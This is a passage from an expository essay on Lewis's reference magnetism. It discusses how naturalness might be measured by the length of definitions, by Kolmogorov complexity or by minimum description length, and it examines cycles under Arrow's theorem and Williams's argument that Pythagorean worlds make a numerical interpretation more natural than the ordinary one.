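Lewis took the canonical vocabulary from fundamental physics, but everyday properties may have no definition in those terms. Williams says he has no idea what a microphysical definition of shoes, string or sealing wax would look like. Shoes can be made of leather, wood or plastic, and what makes something a shoe seems to depend more on feet and people's purposes than on the arrangement of its particles. An infinite list of possible arrangements might pick out the shoes, but the contrived counterpart of "shoe" under a permutation would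 presumably need an infinite list too, so length of definition would not separate them. Williams credits this doubt about finite definitions to a 1995 work by Sider.

Lewis had the opposite worry, that having a finite definition was too easy a test because many highly unnatural properties would pass it. Defenders of his measure therefore need shoes to have a finite definition that is shorter than those of contrived rivals. They might build this definition in stages, from physics through chemistry and biology to people and their purposes. But until someone writes it out, the claim that shoes score better rests on a judgement that they are more natural, which the measure was supposed to establish.

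Physics also leaves some choice about which predicates are basic. Dorr and Hawthorne consider the view, which Lewis sometimes seems to hold, that each exact mass is a perfectly natural property. A law relating mass to other quantities would then be an enormous disjunction with a clause for every mass. Adding relations between masses to the vocabulary would shorten the law but make some of the vocabulary redundant, and Lewis wanted the perfectly natural properties to be independent of one another.

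### The special sciences

A second option is to count some properties from geology, biology and other sciences as perfectly natural, which would make definitions of cats and rivers much shorter. Jonathan Schaffer has defended a view of this kind. Its supporters can point out that laws, causes and objective similarities occur in these sciences as well as in physics.

Williams raises several objections. Biology does not obviously help to define many everyday words, including words for artefacts and actions and words such as "cruel" that both describe and evaluate. If biology supplies canonical vocabulary, it is also hard to see why psychology and semantics should not do so. But if the vocabulary includes "believes" or "refers", the theory no longer explains meaning in terms of something else. There is also a metaphysical problem, because many of Lewis's followers hold that perfectly natural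 properties can vary independently. This would imply that two things could be exactly alike physically but differ biologically.

### Comparative naturalness without definitions

A third option is to drop definitions and take "more natural than" as basic. People introduce the idea with comparisons, such as green with grue, and these comparisons seem clearer than any definition of green in terms of physics. But an interpreter has to rank whole interpretations, and a ranking of single properties may not determine a ranking of interpretations. In Williams's example, a language has three predicates, and three candidate interpretations, A, B and C, assign different properties to each of them.

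| Predicate | Most natural meaning | Second | Least natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rock" | A's | B's | C's |
| "tree" | B's | C's | A's |
| "human" | C's | A's | B's |

A does better than B on two words out of three, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two. The result is a cycle, like those that can arise when voters rank three candidates. Lengths avoid this problem because we can add them, which we can't do with bare rankings. We could stipulate that naturalness comes in numerical amounts, but the more structure we build into a basic notion, the less attractive it is to leave that notion unexplained. Williams reports that Hansen and Morreau have since argued that a version of Arrow's theorem, which limits how fairly any voting system can combine rankings, also raises a problem for combining rankings of naturalness.

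### English

English has short expressions for shoes and sealing wax, but Williams mentions two further difficulties with using it to measure length of definition. First, English contains the word "that". A theorist who can point to a contrived property and call it "that" has a one-word definition of it, so the permuted interpretation becomes as eligible as the standard one. Second, we could no longer use the measure to predict what disputed words refer to. In Lewis's language, we could compare the definitions of rest mass and relativistic mass and conclude which one Newton's "mass" referred to. In English, the shortest definition of what "mass" refers to is "mass", whichever of the two that is.

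In general, the closer the canonical language is to English, the easier it is to define everyday words, but the language also includes more of the choices that naturalness was meant to explain. The language of physics has the fewest such choices, which is a reason to prefer it in principle, but nobody can carry out the measurement in it.

### Length and resemblance

Even with the right language, length may not measure what Lewis wanted. He introduced natural properties as those whose bearers resemble one another, and Dorr and Hawthorne show that a property with a short definition can have very dissimilar bearers. Among any three things that are all extremely unlike one another, every property either applies to at least two or fails to apply to at least two, so either the property or its negation has two very dissimilar bearers. If natural properties must make their bearers alike, a property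 and its negation are therefore never both even moderately natural. But their definitions differ in length only by a "not". For example, "is not an electron" is only one word longer than "is an electron", although electrons are alike and many non-electrons are very unlike one another.

Dorr and Hawthorne suggest a possible reconciliation: how similar two things are depends on the total naturalness of all the properties they share and all the properties that only one of them has. But any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, and Dorr and Hawthorne do not try to say how such totals would work. As things stand, someone who measures naturalness by length has to accept that some properties with short definitions belong to very dissimilar things.

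### Natural meanings for logical words

Every canonical language needs logical words, and the choice of logical words also affects how long definitions are. Williams points out that if any connective is allowed, the measure becomes trivial, because one complicated connective joining 25 sentences could replace a long string of "and"s and "not"s. He suggests that a follower of Lewis could treat only a few connectives as elite, such as conjunction and negation. Sider goes further by extending naturalness to expressions of every kind, so that each word of the canonical language stands for something perfectly natural.

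Sider also has an argument from meaning. As with "plus", some deviant meaning of "everything" matches the usual one in every sentence people have uttered but differs in new sentences. Something must exclude it, and Sider proposes that the usual meaning is more natural. In *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, Sud says an opponent could resist this by appealing to how people would use sentences if they were perfectly rational and had unlimited resources. Those idealised habits might cover every sentence and so exclude the deviant meaning.

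Sud therefore looks for rival interpretations that agree with the standard one on all sentences, so that no amount of use could distinguish them. In an example he cites from Williams, an interpreter uses a version of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem to shrink the range of "everything" to a countable collection (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) without changing the truth conditions of any sentence. The predicates can keep their usual meanings, so if only predicates count towards naturalness, the two interpretations score the same.

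Sud's first result is that reference magnetism cannot give "everything" a determinate meaning if only predicates have more and less natural meanings. The second, under a slightly stronger assumption about the limits of what the language can express, is that it cannot give predicates determinate meanings either. Anyone who relies on naturalness to keep the number 2 out of the extension of "dog" would then have to accept natural meanings for logical words as well. Some philosophers see no problem with this, because they think logical words also stand for properties, namely properties of properties or of propositions.

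### How much the choice of logical words matters

Carcassi and Szymanik (2022), in *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, measured the lengths of definitions in a domain small enough to cover completely. Four yes-or-no properties, such as being small or square, yield 2⁴ = 16 kinds of object. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to divide these kinds into members and non-members, and each division is a category. A category's complexity is the length of the shortest formula that picks it out. Of the 16 possible logical operators on one or two sentences, they kept the nine that could affect these lengths.

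The effect appears even in their formulas for two properties, p and q. The lengths below include every operator and letter. NAND means "not both", and NOR means "neither".

| Category | NOT, AND, OR, NOR | NAND alone | NOT, OR, EXACTLY ONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| both p and q | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| at least one of p and q | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| exactly one of p and q | 7 | 11 | 3 |

With the first set of operators, "both" is simpler than "exactly one", but with the third it is more complex. Each set can express every category, so neither is defective.

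For four properties the differences are larger. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Cognitive Thermometers*, give figures from a later study by Carcassi and Szymanik. With all nine operators, no category needs more than 8 symbols. Some need 16 with NAND alone, and some need 35 with only OR and NOT. The 2022 paper gives a maximum of 26 for NAND, so the exact figures may depend on how one counts, but the spread is wide either way.

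The later study tested whether the operators people think with can be identified from how they learn categories. It used simulated experiments, in which the researchers knew the right answer, and they could recover the true operators from the learning data in well under one per cent of cases. Success required few operators, a learner with a strong preference for simple formulas, and a favourable experimental design. This counts against replacing Lewis's metaphysical choice of language with a psychological one, at least if the evidence is how people learn categories. Many sets of operators would fit that evidence, so the original problem of interpretation would remain.

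### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity promises a measure that depends less on the choice of language. It uses a universal machine, meaning a computer that can imitate any other when given a suitable program. For a universal machine U and a string x of binary digits,

K_U(x) = the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop.

A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a short program with a loop can print them. Most strings have no such short program. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are more than ten bits shorter than a string of n binary digits, so these programs can print fewer than one in a thousand of those strings.

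No program can compute K for every string, because no general method can determine which of the shorter programs will ever stop. Researchers therefore approximate K or use a weaker language. *A theory of memory for binary sequences* describes languages that use loops and similar devices and can express any sequence, but are limited enough for complexity to be computable. It treats the length of the shortest logical formula, the measure Carcassi and Szymanik used, as closely related to Kolmogorov complexity.

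In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned program length into a simplicity prior. A hypothesis whose program is L bits long receives the weight 2⁻ᴸ, which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add to at most 1, as probabilities must. In the full version, a hypothesis gets the combined weight of all the programs that make the same predictions, and the shortest contributes most.

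Suppose two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, have programs of L₁ and L₂ bits. After some data D, the odds between them are

P(H₁ given D) / P(H₂ given D) = 2^(L₂ − L₁) × P(D given H₁) / P(D given H₂).

The second factor measures how well each hypothesis predicted the data, so the formula also determines how much misfit a shorter program can outweigh. If both hypotheses predicted the data equally well, this factor is 1 and only the difference in length matters. This is true of green and grue before t, and of addition and quaddition for someone who has only done small sums. On any ordinary machine, the natural way to program quaddition is to start with the program for addition and insert a test for numbers of 57 or more and an instruction to answer 5. The program for quaddition is therefore longer, much as Lewis thought quaddition less natural because its definition needs an extra disjunction.

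### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, but only up to a point. According to the invariance theorem, for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof relies on V being universal, which means some program makes V imitate U. If we put that program in front of U's shortest program for x, V will print x. So V's shortest program for x is longer than U's by at most the length of the imitation program. The same argument works with the machines exchanged, and c is the length of the longer of the two imitation programs. So c depends on the machines but not on x.

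A constant of 20 bits is negligible if x takes a million bits to describe. But the odds between two hypotheses depend on the difference between their description lengths, where 20 bits can matter a great deal. Suppose that "all emeralds are green" takes 100 bits on one machine and "all emeralds are grue" takes 110. The table compares this machine with three others, on which each length differs from these figures by at most 20 bits.

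| Machine | Green | Grue | Odds when both fit the data equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 bits | 110 bits | 1,024 to 1 for green |
| Both 20 bits longer | 120 bits | 130 bits | 1,024 to 1 for green |
| Grue 20 bits shorter | 100 bits | 90 bits | 1,024 to 1 for grue |
| Green 20 bits longer, grue 20 bits shorter | 120 bits | 90 bits | about 1.07 billion to 1 for grue |

The theorem permits machines that change the two lengths equally or differently. If both lengths change equally, the odds stay the same. If only one changes by 20 bits, the odds change by a factor of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, which here reverses them. If each changes by 20 bits in opposite directions, the factor is 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion.

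More evidence can overcome the constant if the hypotheses make different predictions. If one hypothesis gives each of twenty observed results probability 1 and the other gives each probability one half, the results change the odds by a factor of 2²⁰. But the green and grue hypotheses make the same predictions about every emerald examined before t, so no number of such emeralds will favor one over the other. The usual reassurance that the choice of machine stops mattering with enough data therefore fails in just the cases that worry philosophers of meaning.

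A universal machine can also be built to shorten a chosen hypothesis, as Lewis's predicate F does. Given a universal machine U and a very long hypothesis, we can design a machine that prints the hypothesis if its program is the single digit 0, and otherwise removes an initial 1 and runs the rest as U would. The new machine is also universal. Its shortest program for the hypothesis is one bit long, and its shortest program for anything else is at most one bit longer than U's. The invariance theorem still holds for the two machines, but the constant is about as large as the number of bits saved on the hypothesis.

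### A privileged language or a chosen machine

Both measures use the length of the shortest description in a fixed vocabulary, and both usually penalise a rule with an added exception. Under either one, someone free to choose the vocabulary can make any particular hypothesis as simple as they like. For Lewis, the way the world is makes one vocabulary correct, whether or not anyone can identify it, and F does not belong to that vocabulary. The theory of Kolmogorov complexity has no correct machine, though it limits how much the length of the shortest description can differ between two machines. We can call the machine with the special instruction contrived, but only by describing it in terms of some other machine.

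The program-length measure also doesn't specify how to encode things as strings of digits. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik observe that the choice of encoding can change how quantifiers, the meanings of words such as "some" and "most", rank in complexity. They prefer to measure how easily neural networks learn a meaning, though networks have biases of their own.

Encoding raises a more basic problem for a theory of reference, because a string of digits represents nothing until something connects it to the world. Predicates of Lewis's canonical language don't have this problem, since they already stand for properties. Program length can rank addition above quaddition because both are operations on numerals, but it cannot determine whether "Billy" refers to the boy or the Taj Mahal unless someone has already decided which strings represent each.

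Dorr and Hawthorne suggest counting the states of a Turing machine, which would combine the two approaches by taking the vocabulary from physics and the measure of length from computing. This would give regular patterns short descriptions and still exclude F, though shoes might still have no definition.

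## How much misfit a gain in naturalness can outweigh

Even if we could measure the length of every definition in Lewis's canonical language, we would learn only which of two interpretations is more natural, and by how much. When the less natural one fits people's use of words better, the theory also needs a rule for how much misfit to accept to avoid each extra connective.

### An exchange rate

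Take again the hundred accepted sentences, where one interpretation makes them all true and a more natural one makes three of them false. Suppose the definitions of the first contain 60 connectives in total and those of the second only 20. The simplest way to weigh fit against naturalness is to give each interpretation a cost,

cost = m + λd,

where m is the number of accepted sentences it makes false and d is the total length of its definitions. The interpretation with the lowest cost is correct. The number λ is the exchange rate, meaning how many false sentences one connective is worth. At a rate of 0.05 the first interpretation costs 3 and the second costs 4, so the first is correct. At a rate of 0.1 they cost 6 and 5, so the second is. Nothing about the speakers or the properties differs between the two calculations.

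Lewis left the rate vague and expected only moderate indeterminacy, in which the rival interpretations have much in common. A detective might introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain crimes, and two people might fit the detective's theory imperfectly and about equally well. The name would then refer equally to both. Similarly, if the rate λ could be anything from 0.05 to 0.1, the words in the example are indeterminate between the two interpretations. A wider range allows more indeterminacy. Lewis was unsure even about W. V. Quine's case, in which a word for rabbits might apply instead to brief stages of rabbits or to their undetached parts. These seemed to him "only a little, if any, less eligible than rabbits themselves".

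A vague rate for trading fit with use against naturalness is enough to rule out the permuted interpretation. That interpretation fits use exactly as well as the standard one, so if its definitions are longer, it is worse overall at any rate above zero. Schwarz points out that Weatherson and Sider have also appealed to magnetism to explain how people can mean the same thing by a word they use differently. That explanation requires a rate high enough for the gain in naturalness to outweigh the misfit with at least one person's use.

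There is also an upper limit on how much misfit a gain in naturalness can outweigh. People had words for cats and stars long before they had words for the colour and flavour of quarks, which are far more natural properties. Lewis explained this by saying that the correct interpretation has the best balance of fit and naturalness. If naturalness could outweigh too much misfit, "cat" would mean something from particle physics. What people mean would then depend mainly on the world and hardly at all on them, and Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, sees little reason to believe such radical versions of magnetism.

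These considerations limit how much misfit a gain in naturalness can outweigh, but they don't settle the exact amount. That is a problem for anyone who endorses reference magnetism, though perhaps not for Lewis, since Schwarz argues in *Against magnetism* that there is no evidence he ever endorsed it.

Setting a tolerance for misfit instead of a rate still requires a number. Weatherson describes the usual reading of Lewis as the view that a predicate means the most natural property that is "more-or-less consistent" with its use. In the example, the second interpretation wins if the tolerance is three false sentences and loses if it is two. A tolerance can also produce a cycle if it applies to differences between interpretations. Suppose we ignore any difference of up to three sentences and choose the more natural of two interpretations. Let A make 100 sentences true, B 98 and C 96, with C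 the most natural and A the least. Then B beats A and C beats B, because each difference is only two sentences, but A beats C, because a difference of four is too large to ignore. A fixed standard, such as at least 97 true sentences out of a hundred, avoids the cycle.

### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Williams gives an example in which naturalness alone produces a similar cycle. Interpretations A, B and C are compared by which is more natural for a majority of the words "rock", "tree" and "human", and each loses to one of the others, so there is no winner. Williams asked whether Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting applies here, and Hansen and Morreau later argued that a version of it does.

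Arrow's theorem concerns any procedure that turns several rankings into one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives its conditions. If each word "votes" by ranking interpretations according to how natural a meaning they give it, the conditions become:

- **Ordering:** the result ranks the interpretations and never contains a cycle.
- **Unrestricted domain:** the procedure can handle any combination of rankings by the words.
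- **Weak Pareto:** if one interpretation gives every word a more natural meaning than another does, it is more eligible.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single word always gets its way.
- **Independence:** the comparison between two interpretations depends only on how the words rank those two.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that no procedure meets all the conditions except in the simplest cases. A defender of naturalness has to give up at least one condition or use more information than rankings contain.

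Williams finds weak Pareto and non-dictatorship plausible for interpretations, and both seem right. If every word gets a more natural meaning, nothing could make the interpretation less eligible, and it would be absurd for "rock" to decide the meanings of all other words. He was less sure that the domain and independence conditions make sense here. Voters can change their minds, whereas naturalness rankings are presumably fixed, since green could not have been less natural than grue. Even so, properties are so abundant that the procedure will meet almost any pattern of rankings somewhere. To produce a cycle, we only need to find three properties of different naturalness for each word and distribute them suitably among interpretations A, B and C. Most such interpretations fit use badly. A defender could restrict the domain to those that fit well if these never formed cycles, but nobody has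 shown that they don't.

Giving up independence would allow a points system, in which an interpretation gets more points the higher it ranks for each word. In Williams's example, with two points for first place and one for second, all three interpretations get three points. In other cases, adding a contrived fourth candidate could change which of the first three wins, although we would have learned nothing new about them. And since there are infinitely many properties, there may be infinitely many places between two candidates, in which case we couldn't assign points by counting places.

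A defender could also accept that some interpretations have no ranking, so that reference is indeterminate among A, B and C. Lewis could tolerate this if the three had much in common, but nothing in the example guarantees that they do.

The most promising response is to use more than rankings. *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow* (2013) makes a parallel argument about another part of Lewis's philosophy: rankings of possible worlds in particular respects cannot determine a ranking of their overall similarity without further assumptions about how to measure those respects. Lengths of definitions are measurements of the required kind. The invented lengths below agree with all of Williams's rankings.

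| Word | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rock" | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| "tree" | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| "human" | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 17 | 11 |

C has the shortest total, so the cycle disappears. This result depends on the lengths themselves, not only on how they rank. If B's meaning for "human" had length 4 instead of 12, every ranking would stay the same, but B would win with a total of 9.

Arrow's theorem also applies when the rankings to be combined are fit and naturalness. With only these two rankings, the tie-breaker view, which ranks interpretations by fit and uses naturalness only to break ties, meets every condition except non-dictatorship. Michael Morreau's abstract on PhilArchive reports a similar argument by Okasha, who used the theorem to argue that no algorithm can choose between scientific theories unless we can measure and compare their merits in suitable ways. Adding up lengths lets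 us compare one word's meaning with another's, but it does not let us compare either with a false sentence.

### Is the force too weak to exist?

A critic can grant that some properties are more natural than others and still deny that this influences meaning. The critic can describe a series of words whose use favours a less natural meaning over a more natural one by smaller and smaller margins. If every word has the meaning its use favours, however small the margin and however unnatural the meaning, then any influence naturalness has is weaker than any amount we could specify. The critic argues that the best explanation is that naturalness has no influence on meaning.

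People can easily refer to very unnatural things, but this is weak evidence that a slightly better fit with use is enough to outweigh a lack of naturalness. Lewis mentioned the object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, and remarked that he had just referred to it. He could presumably have named it too. But someone who introduces a name by an explicit description will defer to that description whenever a question arises, so almost all of the name's use supports the odd referent. Better evidence would come from cases in which use favours the less natural meaning only slightly, but people's judgements about those cases are much less clear.

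The argument as it stands does not refute the tie-breaker view. In a dictionary, the second letter of a word never outweighs the first, so "az-" comes before "ba-" however far apart the second letters are. Yet the second letter determines the order of all words that begin alike. Similarly, any difference in fit outweighs a tie-breaker, so it will seem arbitrarily weak whenever fit differs, but it can still decide between interpretations that fit equally well. To refute the tie-breaker view, a critic would have to show that naturalness fails to decide exact ties.

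The argument does show that the evidence for a tie-breaker has to come from determinate reference. If "Billy" determinately refers to the boy, something must exclude the permuted interpretation, and that could be naturalness. Someone who thinks causation excludes it, or who agrees with Davidson that there is no determinate reference to explain, has no reason to believe in the tie-breaker.

The view also has an awkward consequence near a tie. If physicists' use of "mass" fits rest mass and relativistic mass equally well, then rest mass is the referent because it is more natural. One more remark that fits only relativistic mass would reverse the result. The obvious remedy is to ignore very small differences in fit, but that again requires a number, to set how small a difference must be to be ignored.

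### Measuring both in bits

Statisticians face a similar choice between smooth and jagged curves. In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed the principle of minimum description length. Its two-part version treats the data as something to send in a message. The first part of the message states a hypothesis H, and the second corrects the errors that a receiver would make by relying on it. The best hypothesis gives the shortest message:

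total length = L(H) + L(D given H).

Both lengths are in bits, so making the hypothesis one bit shorter offsets one additional bit of correction. This matches the formula for odds under a simplicity prior.

Schwarz compares two candidate meanings for "tiger": *tiger*, and *animal that looks like a tiger from a distance*. Suppose the first takes 40 bits to define and the second 130. Suppose also that the record contains 1,000 occasions on which a speaker either called an animal a tiger or denied that it was one, and that the receiver already knows which animals they were. The first meaning has twelve exceptions, all occasions on which a speaker called a distant look-alike a tiger. The second has one exception, a pale tiger that does not look like one from a distance but that a speaker recognised anyway.

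The answers are all yes or no, so correcting one only requires identifying the occasion. Picking out one occasion from 1,000 takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The message for the simpler meaning therefore takes 40 + 12 × 10 = 160 bits. The message for the more complicated meaning takes 130 + 10 = 140 bits, so the more complicated meaning is preferred.

With only 100 occasions, there might be one exception to the simpler meaning and none to the other. Identifying that exception among the 100 takes about 7 bits, so the simpler meaning is clearly preferable, with a total of 47 bits to the other's 130.

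The result for 1,000 occasions depends on whether the message lists the twelve exceptions or identifies them as a set. A list also gives their order, which the receiver doesn't need. There are about 479 million ways to order twelve items, so the list uses about 29 unnecessary bits. Identifying the exceptions as a set takes 91 bits instead of 120, and the simpler meaning then wins with a total of 131 bits against 140. The table compares the two methods and adds a record of 2,000 occasions. It doesn't count the bits needed to state how many exceptions there are, which can be the same for both meanings.

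| Occasions | Exceptions (tiger, look-alike) | Bits with a list (tiger, look-alike) | Bits with a set (tiger, look-alike) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1, 0 | 47, 130 | 47, 130 |
| 1,000 | 12, 1 | 160, 140 | 131, 140 |
| 2,000 | 24, 2 | 303, 152 | 224, 151 |

By 2,000 occasions, the complicated meaning scores better on both methods. The message contains the definition once but a correction for every exception, so a fixed advantage of 90 bits matters less as exceptions accumulate. Candidates that agree on every recorded occasion, as green and grue do before t, need the same corrections, so the one with the shorter definition keeps its full advantage. With enough data, minimum description length therefore acts like a tie-breaker.

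### Does the rate suit a theory of meaning?

In statistics, simplicity matters less as data accumulate. This is a virtue there because the data are evidence about something that was true all along. On Lewis's approach, however, the record of use helps make an interpretation correct. If the shortest message determined meaning, "tiger" would have meant tiger after a hundred uses and something else after two thousand, even though speakers kept making the same mistakes at the same rate.

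A defender could measure fit by the proportion of exceptions, which does not grow as the record gets longer. But a proportion is not measured in bits, so the defender would again need a separate exchange rate between it and length. Alternatively, fit could cover everything speakers are disposed to say in possible situations. There are so many of these situations that the exceptions would outweigh any ordinary difference in length, and naturalness would only break ties.

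It is also unclear what counts as part of the meaning. Adding a 90-bit clause about look-alikes seen from a distance to the 40-bit definition of tiger gives a 130-bit message that predicts the whole record, including the pale tiger. The clause could be part of the definition, so that "tiger" applies to tigers and to these look-alikes, or it could equally be a description of when speakers make mistakes. The message is about the same length either way, so its length cannot determine whether the speakers are wrong. Lewis's measure does distinguish the two readings, since it counts only the length of definitions, but then we need some other way to penalize descriptions of error.

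The number of bits an exception adds also depends on how reliable we assume speakers are. If they go wrong with probability ε on each occasion, a mistake takes log₂((1 − ε)/ε) more bits to encode than a correct use. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, that is about 10 bits, so a definition that is 90 bits shorter can outweigh nine additional mistakes. It can outweigh 13 at an error rate of 1 per cent and 28 at 10 per cent. Nobody can measure the error rate in advance, because which uses are mistakes depends on what the word means. But one can estimate it separately for each interpretation, which is roughly what encoding the exceptions as a set does.

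Lengths in bits also depend on the defining language, even if physics supplies its vocabulary. With 16 basic symbols, each symbol takes 4 bits, so a definition ten symbols long takes 40. If physicists discovered enough perfectly natural properties to raise the number of symbols to 64, each would take 6 bits and the same definition would take 60. Every difference in length between definitions would grow by half, so a discovery about particles would let naturalness outweigh more mistakes about tigers. A code that gives shorter strings to frequently used symbols would reduce this effect, but someone would have to choose the code.

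More data can keep such choices from affecting the result when the candidates disagree about recorded uses. With exceptions encoded as a set, the simpler meaning of "tiger" leads by 9 bits at 1,000 occasions, so a change of language that shifted the difference by 20 bits would reverse the result. At 2,000 occasions the complicated meaning leads by 73 bits, and the same change would not reverse it.

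## Proofs that a natural interpretation can be wrong or tied

Naturalness rules out the permuted interpretation only if its definitions are longer than the standard ones, and Williams explains why they seem to be. Suppose the shortest definition of running has n symbols. The obvious way to define the permuted meaning of "runs" is to add a reference to the permutation φ, so the word applies to x when the thing that φ moves to x is running. This definition has at least n + 1 symbols. Anyone who builds a deviant interpretation by altering the standard one likewise starts with the standard definitions and adds to them.

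Naturalness depends on the shortest definition, which may not be the obvious one, so Lewis's theory doesn't guarantee that every crazy interpretation has longer definitions than the standard one. Williams argues that in some possible worlds a crazy interpretation would beat the standard one, and he mentions symmetrical cases in which one might tie with it.

### Building an interpretation out of numbers

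The argument that a natural interpretation can be wrong uses a theorem that Putnam also relied on. The theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, is that every consistent set of first-order sentences has a model. First-order sentences are built from names, predicates and logical words such as "not", "and" and "everything", where "everything" ranges only over objects. In 1949 the logician Leon Henkin published a proof that constructs the model from the sentences themselves.

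Williams illustrates the construction with a theory that has one predicate and two sentences, "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog":

1. Introduce a name for each thing that the theory says exists. This adds "Fido is a dog" and "Betsy is not a dog".
2. Extend the theory, keeping it consistent, until it contains either each sentence of the enlarged language or that sentence's negation. If this adds new claims that something exists, return to step 1. In general the two steps may have to alternate infinitely many times.
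3. Put two names in the same group if the theory says they name the same thing. Here "Fido" and "Betsy" go into separate groups, since only one of them names a dog. The groups are the objects of the model.
4. Let each name refer to its own group, and let "dog" apply to a group if the theory says that a name in it names a dog.

"Dog" now applies to the group containing "Fido" and not to the group containing "Betsy", so both original sentences are true. The proof doesn't depend on what the objects are, so we can replace each group with a different object of any kind. If we replace the first group with 0 and the second with 1, "dog" applies only to the number 0.

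This construction never uses the ordinary meaning of "dog", so the argument about n + 1 symbols doesn't apply. The construction even yields models of consistent theories that arguably have no intended interpretation, such as arithmetic combined with the denial of a true sentence that is unprovable in arithmetic. To find out whether the numerical meaning of "dog" is less natural than the ordinary one, we would have to compare the actual lengths of their definitions.

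### Pythagorean worlds

Williams argues that in some possible worlds the numerical meanings would have the shorter definitions. His target is the simple theory that Lewis discussed in reply to Putnam, on which fit consists in making accepted sentences true:

1. Among the interpretations that make a community's accepted sentences true, a more natural one is better.
2. The accepted sentences are consistent and leave open that there are only finitely many things, so an interpretation about finitely many numbers makes them true.
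3. The definitions in the numerical interpretation contain at most some fixed number of connectives, m, however the world is at the microscopic level.
4. In some possible worlds that are like ours from quarks upwards, the definitions in the ordinary interpretation contain more than m connectives.
5. So in those worlds the ordinary interpretation is not the correct one, although people there say and do exactly what we do.

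The ceiling in the third premise exists because anyone can define a finite set by listing its members. Suppose the model contains n numbers. The definition of "dog" is a list such as "x = 3 or x = 8 or …", with at most n entries and n − 1 uses of "or". For a predicate that relates two things, such as "chases", the list contains pairs. It has at most n² pairs, with one "and" in each and an "or" between each pair and the next, which makes at most 2n² − 1 connectives. With a million numbers, 10,000 predicates like "dog" and 1,000 like "chases", the total is at most about 2 × 10¹⁵. Defining the numbers and restricting "everything" to them would add to this, but the total would still be finite.

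The fourth premise rests on a series of imagined worlds. The first duplicates ours except that its quarks consist of smaller particles. In the next, those particles consist of smaller ones still, and so on. Since Lewis places the perfectly natural properties only at the lowest level, each new layer lengthens the chain of definitions from that level up to dogs. If the definition of a dog begins with 1,000 connectives, each joining two parts, it mentions basic predicates 1,001 times. If each layer replaces every mention with a definition that has two connectives and three mentions, the number of mentions triples with each layer. After ten layers there are about 59 million. After 26 there are about 2.5 × 10¹⁵, so this one definition is longer than all the lists in the example put together. Further layers would offset the length added by defining the numbers.

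People in all these worlds accept the same sentences, so the numerical interpretation fits equally well in each. Williams calls a world Pythagorean if the numerical interpretation is more natural there than the ordinary one. A still stranger interpretation might be more natural than the numerical one, and Williams doesn't claim otherwise, but the ordinary interpretation still wouldn't be the most natural.

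The fourth premise needs more support, because the shortest definition may not get longer when the obvious one does. Williams found the same gap in Lewis's answer to the permutation argument. But Williams can choose a world where each kind of quark consists of a vast number of particles in an irregular arrangement. Most irregular arrangements of particles have no short description, just as most long strings of digits have no short program.

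The finiteness assumption in the second premise restricts the argument less than it seems to. If our own accepted sentences imply that there are infinitely many numbers or points of space, Williams asks us to consider a more cautious community that has no view on such matters. He also extends the argument to richer languages, though for a language that can talk about what is possible, he has to assume that the community has no view on whether there could have been more than some finite number of things.

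If the argument is sound, the simple theory has three unwelcome consequences. First, what people refer to could depend on microscopic facts that make no difference to anything they observe. Philosophers already accept a mild version of this, since "water" might refer to a different liquid in a world where the rivers had a different chemical make-up, but there the word still refers to a liquid, not a number. Second, our own world could be Pythagorean, since both totals are enormous and nobody knows which is larger. Third, even if our world is not Pythagorean, we have no reason to be confident of this, so we don't know that "dog" refers to dogs. Williams finds this especially disturbing, because one reason for wanting determinate reference was to preserve our knowledge of what words mean.

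Using naturalness only as a tie-breaker doesn't avoid these results. The numerical interpretation makes every accepted sentence true, so the ordinary interpretation can at best fit equally well, and the tie-breaker would then favour the numerical one.

### Is making sentences true enough for fit?

Weatherson rejects the first premise because he holds that a correct interpretation must also make sense of what speakers and hearers do. In his example of the beer in the fridge, he first suggests that it would be irrational for O'Leary to assert a complicated mathematical claim without knowing more mathematics than most people. But the claim is a necessary truth, and on Lewis's account of belief there may be a sense in which everyone knows every necessary truth. Weatherson therefore relies mainly on the point that the numerical interpretation cannot explain why the hearer, Daniels, walks to the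 fridge.

Michael Morreau objected that the walk might be a rational reply to the mathematical claim, in some complicated sign language. Weatherson answers with an example of a more burdensome action. When Mayor Michael Bloomberg announced that Lower Manhattan was being evacuated before a hurricane, Weatherson's family packed up and left with an infant. It would be irrational to go to so much trouble to make a mathematical remark, particularly to someone who would never see it.

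This reply works, and explains why the ceiling disappears on a richer account of fit. Suppose an interpretation has to give "The beer is in the fridge" its ordinary truth conditions. A numerical interpretation can do this only by specifying that a certain number counts as "in the fridge" in exactly the situations where the beer is in the fridge. The obvious way to pick out those situations is to mention beer and fridges, whose definitions get longer with each layer of microphysics. Williams acknowledges that he hasn't shown that Lewis's theory of conventions leads to Pythagorean worlds, though he thinks it isn't obvious that the theory avoids them.

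Weatherson's reply assumes that people's beliefs and desires have determinate contents. Williams points out that some philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, take beliefs to be sentences in an inner language of thought. These philosophers might want to interpret those sentences in the same way, so that most of them come out true. The numerical interpretation would then be a candidate for the content of thought as well, and Daniels's belief about the beer could turn out to be about numbers. To exclude this, the theorist has to require from the start that an interpretation of thought make sense of behaviour. Lewis's own account of thought includes this requirement, but the simple theory does not.

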